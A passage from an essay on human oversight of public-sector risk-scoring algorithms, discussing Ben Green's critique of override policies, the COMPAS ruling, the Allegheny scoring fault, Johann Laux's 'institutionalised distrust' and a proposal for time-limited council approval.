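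According to Green, the policies can therefore do harm. They reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe because a person can overrule it, and they shift the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. One of his examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court had concerns about the score's errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green thinks the government should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides before anyone trusts it.

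When a software fault in Allegheny produced wrong scores, staff coped well with those that were too low but less well with those that were too high. This is a partial reply to Green, who mentions the case but sets it against studies in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Another reply is that removing the human would be worse, since Allegheny's score alone would have widened the racial gap in investigations. That is a good argument against automation, but Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, not to automate the decision.

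The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes what the EDPS summarises as "institutionalised distrust". He argues that agencies should assume human overseers will make mistakes and have biases, and design the oversight accordingly. Agencies would rotate the overseers, have several people share decisions, publish test results and let affected people go to court. Laux concedes that this would not make AI systems free of risk.

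His proposal is similar to Green's, which is that an agency should publish a written justification, including evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it adopts the tool. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. Green's concern is still relevant in 2026. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

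The main disagreement is about when to gather the evidence. Green wants it before adoption, while an agency can fairly reply that only real use will show how its workers behave under pressure. A silent run and a simulation can provide some of the evidence beforehand. For the rest, an elected council could approve the tool for one year and write the conditions for suspension into the approval. Use of the tool would end after that year unless the council had seen the monitoring results and voted to continue.
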